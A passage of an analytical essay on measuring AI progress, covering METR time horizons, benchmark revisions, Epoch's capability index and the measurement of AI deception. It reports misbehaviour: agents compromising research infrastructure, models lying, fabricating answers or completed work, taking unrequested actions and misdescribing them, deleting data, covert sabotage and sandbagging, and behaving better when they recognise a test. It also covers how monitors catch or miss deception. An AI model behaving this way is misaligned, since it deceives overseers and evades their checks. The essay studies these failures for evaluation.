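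OpenAI could fix this by keeping a sample of old requests and giving them to each new model. METR has piloted something similar with people using the models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study covered only one task, whose result can be measured simply by timing the script. But it measures how much people get done, which is much closer than a test score to what Narayanan and Kapoor want, and METR can repeat it with every new model.

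Naam used little data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI, and considers that Anthropic may be far ahead. METR's investigation of Anthropic offers some evidence for that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads it as showing that capabilities there improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI is probably the main reason they are still improving at that pace. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that this would require AI to speed up researchers' labor about tenfold.

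The doubling comes from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, so it is another benchmark result and doesn't answer Naam. The rest of the evidence may answer him, but skeptics can't be expected to update on evidence they aren't allowed to see. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

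### Running for hours is not the same as working alone

An AI with a long time horizon isn't necessarily left to work alone for that long. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. Yet people had stepped in at least once during most of the successful 4–8-hour tasks. People also still chose the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

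An agent's measured success rate depends on how human interventions are counted. In Udinmwen's account of the November data, agents finished 46% of the multi-hour tasks without human help. If OpenAI counts only unaided successes, it will miss some competent agents that a researcher interrupted out of impatience, but counting every success would also credit agents that failed until a researcher rescued them. A public series would do best to report both numbers. It would also need to record how much supervision people chose to give, since they may stop checking an agent because it has improved or because they are busy.

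### From ability to harm

Even if everyone agreed that agents could do a month of real work alone, they could still disagree about the danger. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents at AI companies can complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress is easy to verify. One of METR's examples is finding security flaws. Someone who has found a flaw can repair it or exploit it, and an agent with a given time horizon could help with either. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an adversary will do, which are skills an AI would need to work against people who are watching it.

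The 50% success rate is also the wrong threshold for many kinds of harm. By the same curve, the model in the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of one hour, has a 5% chance of completing a 30-hour task and a 99% chance of completing an 18-second one. A criminal who can retry freely may be content with 5%, since 14 independent tries would give better than even odds. The published horizon then understates the length of task to worry about, though retrying helps less if the model always fails at the same step. An AI that wanted to sabotage its developer unnoticed might get only one try and need a success rate close to 99%, in which case the published horizon overstates the length of task to worry about.

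Horizons also don't measure whether a model is inclined to do harm, or what would stop it. Suppose a new model raises the chance that an agent could carry out some act of sabotage from 10% to 50%, while better monitoring cuts the share of attempts that get through from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. If agents try as often as before, successful sabotage becomes half as common, whereas with the old monitoring it would have become five times as common.

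OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows that developers do tighten safeguards as models become more capable, though sometimes late. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. On 7 August, early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement-learning work on Astra-class models fell by another 59%, though most of the freed capacity went to other models. A time-horizon chart of those weeks would not show the break-in or OpenAI's response.

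Most of the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, and still thought an existential catastrophe very unlikely. Longer time horizons on the chart might persuade them that AI will reach that level sooner, but give them little reason to expect a catastrophe.

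## Comparing models across changing tests

Even the limited claim that AI is improving quickly depends on comparing models that never took the same test. GPT-2, from 2019, would fail every task that separates today's best models, and those models would pass nearly everything METR gave GPT-2. Any AI series that runs for more than a few years is therefore made of shorter series joined together. A skeptic can reasonably ask whether a rise in the line comes from better models or from a change in measurement at one of the joins. Such a change can cause a structural break, a jump or bend in the line that has nothing to do with AI.

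### How a test wears out

A test is saturated when the best models succeed so often that it no longer measures their ability. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model rated 145 on Epoch's capability scale should score about 48% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and one rated 150 about 72%. By the same formula, a model rated 160 should score 95.5% and one rated 165 98.4%. A five-point improvement therefore adds 24 percentage points in the middle of the test's range but only about three near the top, where chance could hide the difference.

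A time horizon can in principle rise without limit, but a given set of tasks can measure it only up to a point. To estimate a model's ability, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which is why its uncertainty interval was so wide. METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

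Saturation also makes results depend more on the choice of method. METR's Alexander Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting a curve to the same results. The reasonable ones gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5, a wider spread than for most other models. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That limit is roughly half the length of the suite's longest task.

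The remedy is to add longer tasks, but these are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024, and that costs rise as models improve. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original horizons took people eight hours or less. Evaluators have to replace a test just when people most want results for the newest models.

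### METR's January 2026 revision

The best-documented replacement so far is METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or easy to cheat, or METR had a better estimate of how long the task takes a human. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, with 102 of them unchanged. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, with Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute develops.

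METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had horizons on the old suite. Companies had withdrawn some of the other 19. Some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and others had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. The 50% horizons of several well-known models moved a good deal:

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
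|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

(METR corrected its fitting program in March 2026, so later figures for the same models differ slightly.)

GPT-4 seemed to improve by more than half between March and November 2023 on the old suite, but the two versions perform equally on the new one. Every new estimate in the table is within METR's old uncertainty interval except the November GPT-4's, which is just below it.

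The changes matter more for the trend than for any single model, because estimates fell for the early models and rose for the later ones. From the March GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on the old suite and 61-fold on the new one. The two models were released 877 days apart, so the doubling time between them drops from 188 days to 148. Across all the leading models since 2023, METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89, which raises annual growth from tenfold to about seventeenfold.

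METR points out that its new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old uncertainty interval, but explains why this is less reassuring than it sounds. The interval allows for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share many tasks and should agree more closely than that. METR concluded that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It still considers the new suite better, and the suite is clearly better in one respect. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, mainly because the suite has more long tasks. Even with this improvement, the new results may not be comparable with the old ones.

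The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because METR had no new results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and kept their old ones. If the new suite had halved those three horizons, roughly as it did GPT-4's, the long-run doubling time would have been about two weeks shorter. That is a small error for a seven-year record. The figures since 2023 and 2024 are more sensitive to such changes, and people draw large conclusions from them. A LessWrong post about the revision, *METR time horizons*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, against threefold before 2024, and took this as a sign that AI might match people at almost everything, with a median estimate of three years.

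### Software, budgets and withdrawn models

To check whether the new software had caused the revision, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes under Vivaria to 6.0 under Inspect, and o3's fell from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The differences in success rates for GPT-4o and o3 were too large to attribute to chance. But on the new tasks, the two programs gave almost the same horizons for GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As METR concluded, the software seems to explain only a small part of the revision, though it can affect a particular model's results on particular tasks.

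This comparison is unusually clean, because the scaffold normally changes along with the model. METR tries out each new model on a small set of practice tasks and picks the scaffold that suits it best, either one of its own or a company's product such as Claude Code. It also limits how many tokens a model may use on a task and checks that the limit was high enough. If METR had kept one scaffold from 2023, it would probably have underrated newer models trained to work with other tools. But because METR picks a scaffold for each model, the series measures the model and scaffold together, and some of the growth may come from better scaffolds or higher token limits.

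For risk, the combination of model and scaffold is probably the right thing to measure, since an attacker would also use the best software available. Measuring how fast the models themselves are improving would require putting an old model in a new scaffold to see how much it gains, which is possible only while the old model is still available. METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks shortly before OpenAI withdrew both models, but had to use the old software. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat those runs.

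### A splice, step by step

When an old suite can't be run on a new model, or an old model on a new suite, someone has to convert between them. Suppose an evaluator has tested models A and B on both suites, and a later, much stronger model only on the new one:

| | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Old ÷ new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Model B | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Later model | Not tested | 400 | Unknown |

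To extend the old series, the evaluator must convert the later model's 400 minutes to old-suite minutes. Using A as the link gives 400 × 1.5 = 600 minutes, and using B gives 400 × 1.2 = 480. The evaluator could honestly report either figure without making an arithmetic error, even though the first is 25% higher.

B is probably the better link because it is closer to the later model. But the ratio fell from 1.5 to 1.2 as models improved, and it may have kept falling. A straight line through A and B on logarithmic scales converts 400 minutes to about 340. At a doubling time of 131 days, the gap between 340 and 600 minutes equals about three and a half months of progress. The two suites also give different rates of past growth, since B's horizon is twice A's on the old suite and two and a half times A's on the new one. If A and B came out a year apart, the doubling time is twelve months on the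 old suite and about nine on the new.

The same exercise can be done for real models with METR's figures. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on the new suite. On the old suite's scale, that is 10.8 hours if Opus 4.5 is the link, 7.7 hours if GPT-5 is, and 18.5 hours if the March GPT-4 is. METR didn't have to choose a link, because it reran enough recent models to draw the whole trend since 2023 on the new suite alone. An evaluator with less money or fewer surviving models would have had to choose one.

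### Linking through shared tasks

Linking two test suites through a single model is unreliable, since that model's results on either suite may be lucky. To compare this year's students with last year's, examiners usually put some of last year's questions into this year's exam and fit one item-response model to both years' answers. If this year's students do better on the shared questions, they are stronger, and if they do equally well on those but worse on the rest, the new questions are harder.

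METR's 102 unchanged tasks could serve the same purpose. The trend on those tasks alone would show how much of the drop from 109 days to 89 came from the other tasks, and METR's public data should let an outsider calculate it. The method assumes that a shared task is equally hard each time. That assumption fails if the solution leaks into training data, because the task then becomes easier for later models for reasons unrelated to ability, and the linked scale exaggerates their progress. Examiners look for shared questions that have become suspiciously easy compared with the others, and evaluators could do the same.

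### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks have no tasks in common, but many models have taken more than one benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this overlap to put models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI now publishes a continuously updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

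C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope α describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. A program estimates every C, D and α together from the scores alone. It doesn't use the models' release dates or the amount of computing power that went into them, so any upward trend comes from the scores.

ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, show how the linking works. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch's scale, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. Suppose one model has taken only ARC-AGI, scoring 72%, and another only WeirdML, scoring 59%. Both come out at about 150. The comparison is possible because other models took both tests, which let Epoch work out how a score on one corresponds to a score on the other. (In practice Epoch wouldn't rate a model on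 so little evidence.)

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These covered only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but they were enough to connect all the models and benchmarks. The index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Pooling benchmarks makes the series much longer than any single benchmark could, because new tests can be added before old ones saturate. It also averages out some of the quirks of individual tests. The pooled scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark.

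Epoch's index is harder to interpret than a measure in hours, because people can picture a five-hour task. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and nobody can work out from a rating of 170 what a model will be able to do. Converting points back into hours, using the rate at the index's launch of about five points per doubling, brings back the uncertainties in METR's measure and assumes that the rate hasn't changed. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a trade-off in which METR gets an interpretable number by tying capability to human time, and Epoch gives that up to combine many more tests.

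The index also has drawbacks as a public record. Because Epoch refits everything jointly, a model's rating can shift even when nobody has tested it again, so a figure someone wrote down last year may not match the website today. Epoch rates a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, so a model that did almost perfectly on nearly everything would have no rating. Pooling postpones saturation, but Epoch still needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think the newest of these look harder than they are, because so few models have done well on them yet.

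The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though no model's answers had changed. A single number also can't describe models with different strengths. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's models did the reverse. Putting people on the same scale is harder still. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, which no single ranking by difficulty can represent, and tries scoring four skills separately instead. That might describe models better, but it would give the public four lines to follow and more choices to argue about.

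Skeptics have the most reason to be careful with claims that the index has sped up. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on artificial data in which progress was steady. It falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise in the data and the length of the record. When the artificial data did contain an acceleration, the method usually found it within two or three months. The method is therefore useful for flagging possible accelerations but poor at confirming them. In the real data, it found that capability rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, just short of the factor of two that Ho and colleagues had set as their threshold.

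METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has sped up also relies on an index of this kind. METR used a different analysis from Ho and colleagues, so the 38% figure doesn't apply directly, but that figure is a good reason to want evidence from outside the index as well.

### Thermometers and shopping baskets

Climate scientists and economists have joined broken series for much longer. In the 1980s the US weather service began replacing the glass thermometers at thousands of volunteer stations with electronic sensors in a different kind of shelter. Robert Quayle and colleagues compared stations that had switched with stations that hadn't, and reported in 1991 that the new equipment lowered recorded daily highs by about 0.4 °C and raised nightly lows by about 0.3 °C. The two errors nearly cancel in the daily average, but the difference between day and night appeared to shrink by 0.7 °C. METR's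 revision similarly left the doubling time since 2019 unchanged but altered the more recent ones, so an unchanged headline figure is poor evidence that a revision was harmless.

The comparison worked because real weather affects neighboring stations alike, so a jump that appears only where the equipment changed must come from the equipment. Berkeley Earth's method of cutting records at such jumps relies on the same fact. For AI, the closest equivalent to a neighboring station is another benchmark. If time horizons jump in the month of a revision and Epoch's index doesn't, the revision is the more likely cause. But this check is much less reliable for benchmarks than for weather stations, because a model can make real improvements at one kind of task and not at another.

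Price statisticians have a problem closer to METR's, because the products they track keep disappearing. When a shop replaces a television with a newer one, they try to record both prices in the same month. If the old set costs $500 and the new one $600, they can treat the extra $100 as payment for a better television and count only later changes as inflation. This is the same as linking two suites at model B. They then multiply the changes together into a chained index. People can disagree about the best method, and the choice measurably affects the result. The US government publishes a standard consumer price index and a chained one that keeps adjusting to what people currently buy. Since 2000 the chained index has risen about a quarter of a percentage point a year more slowly, which adds up to about 6% over 25 years.

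Frequent linking can also cause a large error that economists call chain drift. Suppose a household spends equal amounts on detergent and bread. Detergent drops to half price for a week, and an index that weights each product by its share of current spending falls to 0.75. The household stocks up, so detergent is now 80% of its spending. When detergent returns to its normal price, the index rises by a factor of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. It ends at 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.35, showing 35% inflation although both prices are back where they started.

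AI suites could drift in a similar way, because evaluators look for new tasks that the current best model fails. Some of those failures are bad luck or peculiar to that model, so the new suite makes it look weaker than it is. If model B should have scored 120 minutes on the new suite but scored 100 because the evaluators had picked tasks it happened to fail, linking at B would inflate every later model's score by 20%. After five such revisions, the series would be at about two and a half times its correct level. The usual uncertainty intervals wouldn't reveal the problem, since each revision would look reasonable by itself.

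### Beyond the first instrument

Extending a scale past everything it has measured is harder than converting between suites, where some models have taken both. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes how scientists extended the temperature scale in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Their thermometers used mercury, which freezes at about −39 °C and boils at about 357 °C. In Siberia in the 1730s, the naturalist Johann Georg Gmelin recorded −120 °F (about −84 °C), far colder than Siberia ever gets, because the mercury had frozen and shrunk. The thermometer still gave a reading, just as METR's program will produce a horizon for a model that has solved nearly every task.

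In 1782, the potter Josiah Wedgwood announced a thermometer for measuring the heat of kilns, made of small pieces of clay that shrink when fired. He used the expansion of silver to connect his scale to Fahrenheit's. He then assumed that the relationship he found where the scales overlapped also held at higher temperatures, so that each further degree of shrinkage stood for the same rise in temperature. His arithmetic was correct, but this assumption led him to put the melting point of silver at about 4,700 °F, when it is actually about 1,760 °F.

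METR did something similar in November 2026, when it added the longer tasks that extended its chart to about a work week. The older tasks provide an overlap, but beyond that overlap, difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate with the time people need to do a task. Nguyen and Fithian recommend estimating each task's difficulty from AI results and plotting it against human time whenever a suite grows. The plot would reveal any stretch where difficulty rises unusually slowly or quickly, which METR's usual straight-line fit wouldn't show.

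The time people take on a task may also fail to measure its difficulty for AI when an evaluator extends the scale to another kind of work. Nguyen and Fithian report that when METR tried tasks that involve understanding videos, the time a task took people had little to do with whether AI succeeded. A time horizon calculated from such tasks would mean little.

The scientists in Chang's account had no true temperature scale to check their instruments against, so they relied partly on testing whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found that mercury thermometers made from different glass disagreed at high temperatures, while thermometers filled with air agreed well, so he trusted the air thermometers. METR could do something similar by randomly splitting its long tasks into two halves and calculating each model's horizon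 from each half. If one half gave a model a horizon of a week and the other gave it a month, the scale wouldn't yet be fit for use at that length.

Agreement between methods that had little in common settled the matter for very high temperatures. Estimates based on the expansion of platinum, the amount of ice that a hot object melted, and the expansion of air were reasonably close to one another and far below Wedgwood's. Epoch's index, experiments on how much faster people work with each new model, and records of the tasks that companies delegate could support time horizons in the same way. At present the agreement is patchy, as the dispute over internal company data shows. These methods are also less independent of one another than the temperature methods were, because companies train their models on the same kinds of checkable problems that most benchmarks contain.

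The doubling time in the November update is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is shorter than METR's January figure for models since 2023 (131 days) but longer than its January figure for models since 2024 (89 days). Whether progress has sped up since January therefore depends on which January figure it is compared with, and the change in tasks further complicates the comparison.

### Rules for changing a test

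A series can continue through many changes of test if the people who maintain it plan for them. They should decide in advance when to replace a suite. For example, they could replace it when a leading model's upper uncertainty limit is more than three times its estimate. Opus 4.5 would have met this condition on METR's old suite, about two months before Opus 4.6 nearly finished the new one.

The old and new suites should then overlap for a while, with at least half a dozen models taking both. These models should range from weak to strong, because a link fitted at one level of ability may be wrong at another. They shouldn't include any model whose failures helped the evaluators choose the new tasks. If the evaluators have to convert scores, they should publish the results of every reasonable link. In the example above, readers would then see a range from 340 to 600 minutes rather than one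 number.

Later overlaps are possible only if someone keeps old models running. Models whose weights anyone can download are the easiest to archive, and the archive should include their scaffold and settings. These models could serve as references, much like NOAA's cylinders of reference gas, but the most capable models usually can't be downloaded. Companies would have to keep giving evaluators access to those models after withdrawing them from sale. Failing that, evaluators should run each model on all their current tasks, including unfinished ones, before they lose access, as METR did with GPT-4.

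Some tasks should never change. An evaluator could keep a secret set of perhaps 50, spread across the whole range of difficulty. The evaluator would run every new model on them, even after the best models had begun to pass them all, and would also use them to test every new scaffold with an old model. If a task turned out to be faulty, the evaluator would remove it from every model's results, including past ones, instead of repairing it for future models. A claim that progress had sped up would be much more convincing if the speed-up also appeared on these tasks, as long as the best models were still failing some of them.

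Old versions should stay public. METR keeps both of its earlier versions online, and Epoch could do the same by saving a dated copy of its index each time it refits the scale. Anyone who quotes a trend should also name the version and the starting year, since METR's January tables alone support doubling times of 89, 109, 131, 165 and 196 days.

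## Rates of deception

Deception rates measure how AI tends to behave, whereas chips, loss and time horizons measure what goes into AI and what it can do. Deception matters for risk because people supervise AI agents largely by reading the agents' own reports. If those reports are false, a longer time horizon means a longer stretch of work that nobody has really checked.

### What counts as deception

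Nobody can measure deception from a false statement alone, because error, hallucination and role-play can all produce the same sentence. Suppose a model tells someone that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It may be making an error, in which case it gives the same wrong answer whenever anyone asks. It may be hallucinating, giving a plausible answer where it has no settled one, and next time it might answer Melbourne. It may be playing a part, because the user asked for a quiz contestant who gets everything wrong. Or it may be deceiving the user, if it answers Canberra when nothing is at stake and Sydney when its instructions give it a reason to mislead.

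Researchers therefore need something to compare the sentence with. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's other answers. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes and is intended to be accepted as true. It counts an answer as a belief only if the model gives it consistently when nobody is pressing it to mislead. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (the report on a model's testing that a company publishes at release) instead called a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. Under this definition, researchers check the response against the chain of thought, which is the working that the model writes out before answering, and against the record of what the model did.

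A model that writes a false press release because its user wants one has lied under the first definition, but probably hasn't deceived anyone under the second. Claiming to have run a test it skipped would count as deception under the second definition, but MASK has no question that would detect this. People worried about catastrophe mostly have in mind a hidden long-term plan, which neither definition requires.

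Even with one definition of deception, borderline cases can change the rate a lot. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, includes a test in which researchers asked questions about charts after removing the images, so the honest reply was that the image was missing. Some prompts also demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, that didn't allow this reply. On those prompts GPT-5.2 made up an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. On prompts with looser formats the figures were 54% and 34.1%. The measured rise between the two models is therefore about 55 percentage points if made-up answers to the strict prompts count as deception, but about 20 if only the looser prompts are considered.

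The other case came from coding tasks that OpenAI designed to be impossible. When the task didn't match the code it was supposed to change, GPT-5.2 tended to write the missing program from scratch. OpenAI called this arguably benign because the model had made a good-faith attempt, but the deception rate on the coding tasks still rose from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 to 25.6% for GPT-5.2. If such attempts made up eight percentage points of GPT-5.2's rate and GPT-5.1 made none, leaving them out would erase the rise.

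Both of OpenAI's explanations may well be right, but the company offered them after seeing the scores, and both make the newer model look better. A public series would need written rules for scoring cases like these before anyone ran the test.

### Checking statements against beliefs

MASK has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Ren and colleagues first give the model a task in which the truth is inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement. Then they ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. A second AI model records the value each answer gives for the fact. A program then compares the values and counts the model as lying if they differ.

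Among the ten models that Ren and colleagues listed, lie rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for xAI's Grok 2. When people labeled 150 examples by hand, their final labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. That is decent but leaves room for bias. If all the disagreements were in the same direction, the true rate behind a measured 45% could be about 31% or 59%.

The lie rate is a share of all examples, including those in which the model dodged the question or had no consistent belief. A model can therefore lower its lie rate by dodging more often. No model was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least a quarter of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results were neither honest answers nor lies.

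The same denominator can distort a trend, because larger models hold consistent beliefs about more of the facts. If a weak model has a belief on 60% of the examples and a strong one on 90%, and both contradict their beliefs half the time, their lie rates are 30% and 45%, although they are equally prone to lie. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more compute tended to lie more often, and this effect could explain part of that pattern. They also calculate rates without the examples in which a model had no belief, which would be a fairer basis for comparing generations.

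The harder objection is that the model may only be playing a role. Ren and colleagues left out obviously fictional prompts. But *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types of prompt in their test, including one that gives the model a draft containing falsehoods and asks it to continue, and another that simply asks for disinformation. A critic could fairly call the result obedience. To address this objection, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterward, outside its assigned role, whether its statement had been true, and its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time. This shows that the model could identify the statement as false, but it may still have been acting.

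MASK has some of what a trend series needs. Its examples are fixed, and 500 of them are private, which gives some protection now that Anthropic has had AI agents train models to do better on public tests of this sort. The published rates can be compared with one another, but they cover 30 models at a single point in early 2025, so they don't show what has happened since.

### Automated audits

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to test how a model behaves over a long conversation or when it has tools to use, which a fixed set of prompts can't show. In Petri, one AI model, the auditor, invents a setting for another, plays its users and fakes the output of its tools. Judge models then score the transcript on traits that include deceiving the user. Each audit starts from a short instruction describing a scenario. One of the newer scenarios gives the model being tested private information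 that could clear someone of blame.

Petri's first run covered 14 models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a larger run in January 2026. Two auditors, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each ran 181 scenarios, producing 362 transcripts per model. Three judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall and rarely deceived users, while earlier generations deceived them much more often. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions that nobody had requested and then misdescribing them when questioned.

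Every model in that run faced the same scenarios, auditors and judges, so the run is among the fairest comparisons of successive models available. However, Petri scores each transcript from 0 to 1, so its averages are not rates. An average of 0.1 could mean that one transcript in ten was thoroughly deceptive or that all of them were slightly deceptive. Anthropic also warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on how many of the scenarios offer an opportunity to misbehave. Petri is therefore useful for ranking models but a poor way to tell the public how often AI deceives people.

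Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people across the industry will see Petri's results as neutral. That should make the results more credible to critics who distrust numbers from AI companies.

### Monitoring real traffic

Only a company with millions of users can count deception in ordinary use. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI ran a monitor, another AI model, over the chains of thought in a large sample of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. OpenAI used the same approach for GPT-5.2 and also gave all four models some fixed tests:

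| Share of responses counted as deceptive | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Questions with the image missing | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% or 89% |

From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, deception in real traffic fell by almost four-fifths, while two of the three fixed tests got worse. Both results can be true, since people seldom ask about missing images. The real-traffic rates don't look like a trend either, because they more than triple with one model and fall sharply with the next. GPT-5.1 learned in training to use a calculator tool to avoid having to cite sources, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, and this may have contributed to the swing.

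The four columns come from two system cards. The first two models answered a representative sample of conversations, while the later figures come from trial traffic before GPT-5.2's release. OpenAI also split the missing-image test by answer format between the two cards. Much of what the monitor flags is fairly minor, such as sounding more confident than the reasoning justified.

On a set of labeled conversations, OpenAI's monitor caught 84% of the deceptive ones (its recall), and 81% of its flags were correct (its precision). The second figure doesn't carry over to real traffic, because when deception is rare, false alarms make up more of the flags. In general,

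flagged share = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, a true rate of 4% shows up as 4.3%, and a true rate of 1% shows up as 1.8%. A fourfold improvement would then look like an improvement of about 2.4-fold.

In 2026 OpenAI changed the method with almost every release:

| System card | Main comparison | What changed |
|---|---|---|
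| GPT-5.4 (March) | GPT-5.2's conversations, with a new final reply from GPT-5.4 | Regenerated replies replaced live traffic; two more kinds of deception |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.4's conversations, treated the same way | A new monitor for coding work |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5's conversations, treated the same way | A substantially rebuilt simulation |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI | Eleven categories of misbehavior instead of six |

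OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced the regenerated replies as a pilot. They let OpenAI estimate a model's behavior before release and test two models on the same conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported that some rates rose and others fell. One increase was in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms. OpenAI expected GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent completed work in ChatGPT about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. In coding work inside the company, however, Sol did seriously objectionable things more often than GPT-5.5. In one case, it wrote in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified when it hadn't.

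OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a clear improvement over Sol. In the simulated coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 0.063% of Astra's tasks (34 flags) and 0.135% of Sol's (73 flags), a gap too large to be chance. These flags also cover misbehavior other than deception, such as deleting data without permission, but flags for milder deception became less common too. In a separate test with coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

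No one has measured deception rates in the same way across more than a few successive models. The existing comparisons are between one model and the next, and each was made under different conditions. OpenAI acknowledges that it couldn't properly check GPT-5.5's actual rates against its forecast because the simulation had changed in the meantime.

### When the model recognizes the test

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, tried to train o3 not to take covert actions, which include lying, sabotage and deliberately doing badly on a test. They taught o3 to reason about written rules against this behavior before acting. Across 26 evaluations, the share of runs with covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

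The trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, rising from 2.3% to 4.5% of runs according to Longterm Wiki. The researchers had evidence that recognizing a test reduces covert behavior, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement. Training might also have made the remaining covert actions harder for a judge to spot.

In the worst case, the model would have acted covertly in every run in which it mentioned a test if it hadn't noticed the test. The true rate would then be at most 0.4% + 4.5% = 4.9%, still far below 13%. So most of the fall was real, unless the model recognized many tests without mentioning them, which nobody could rule out.

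Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, causes trouble because of simple arithmetic. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, and otherwise behaves as usual,

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognized)

With a true rate of 10%, a model that recognizes 60% of its tests has a measured rate of 4%. If successive models get better at recognizing tests, a series falls steadily while nothing improves:

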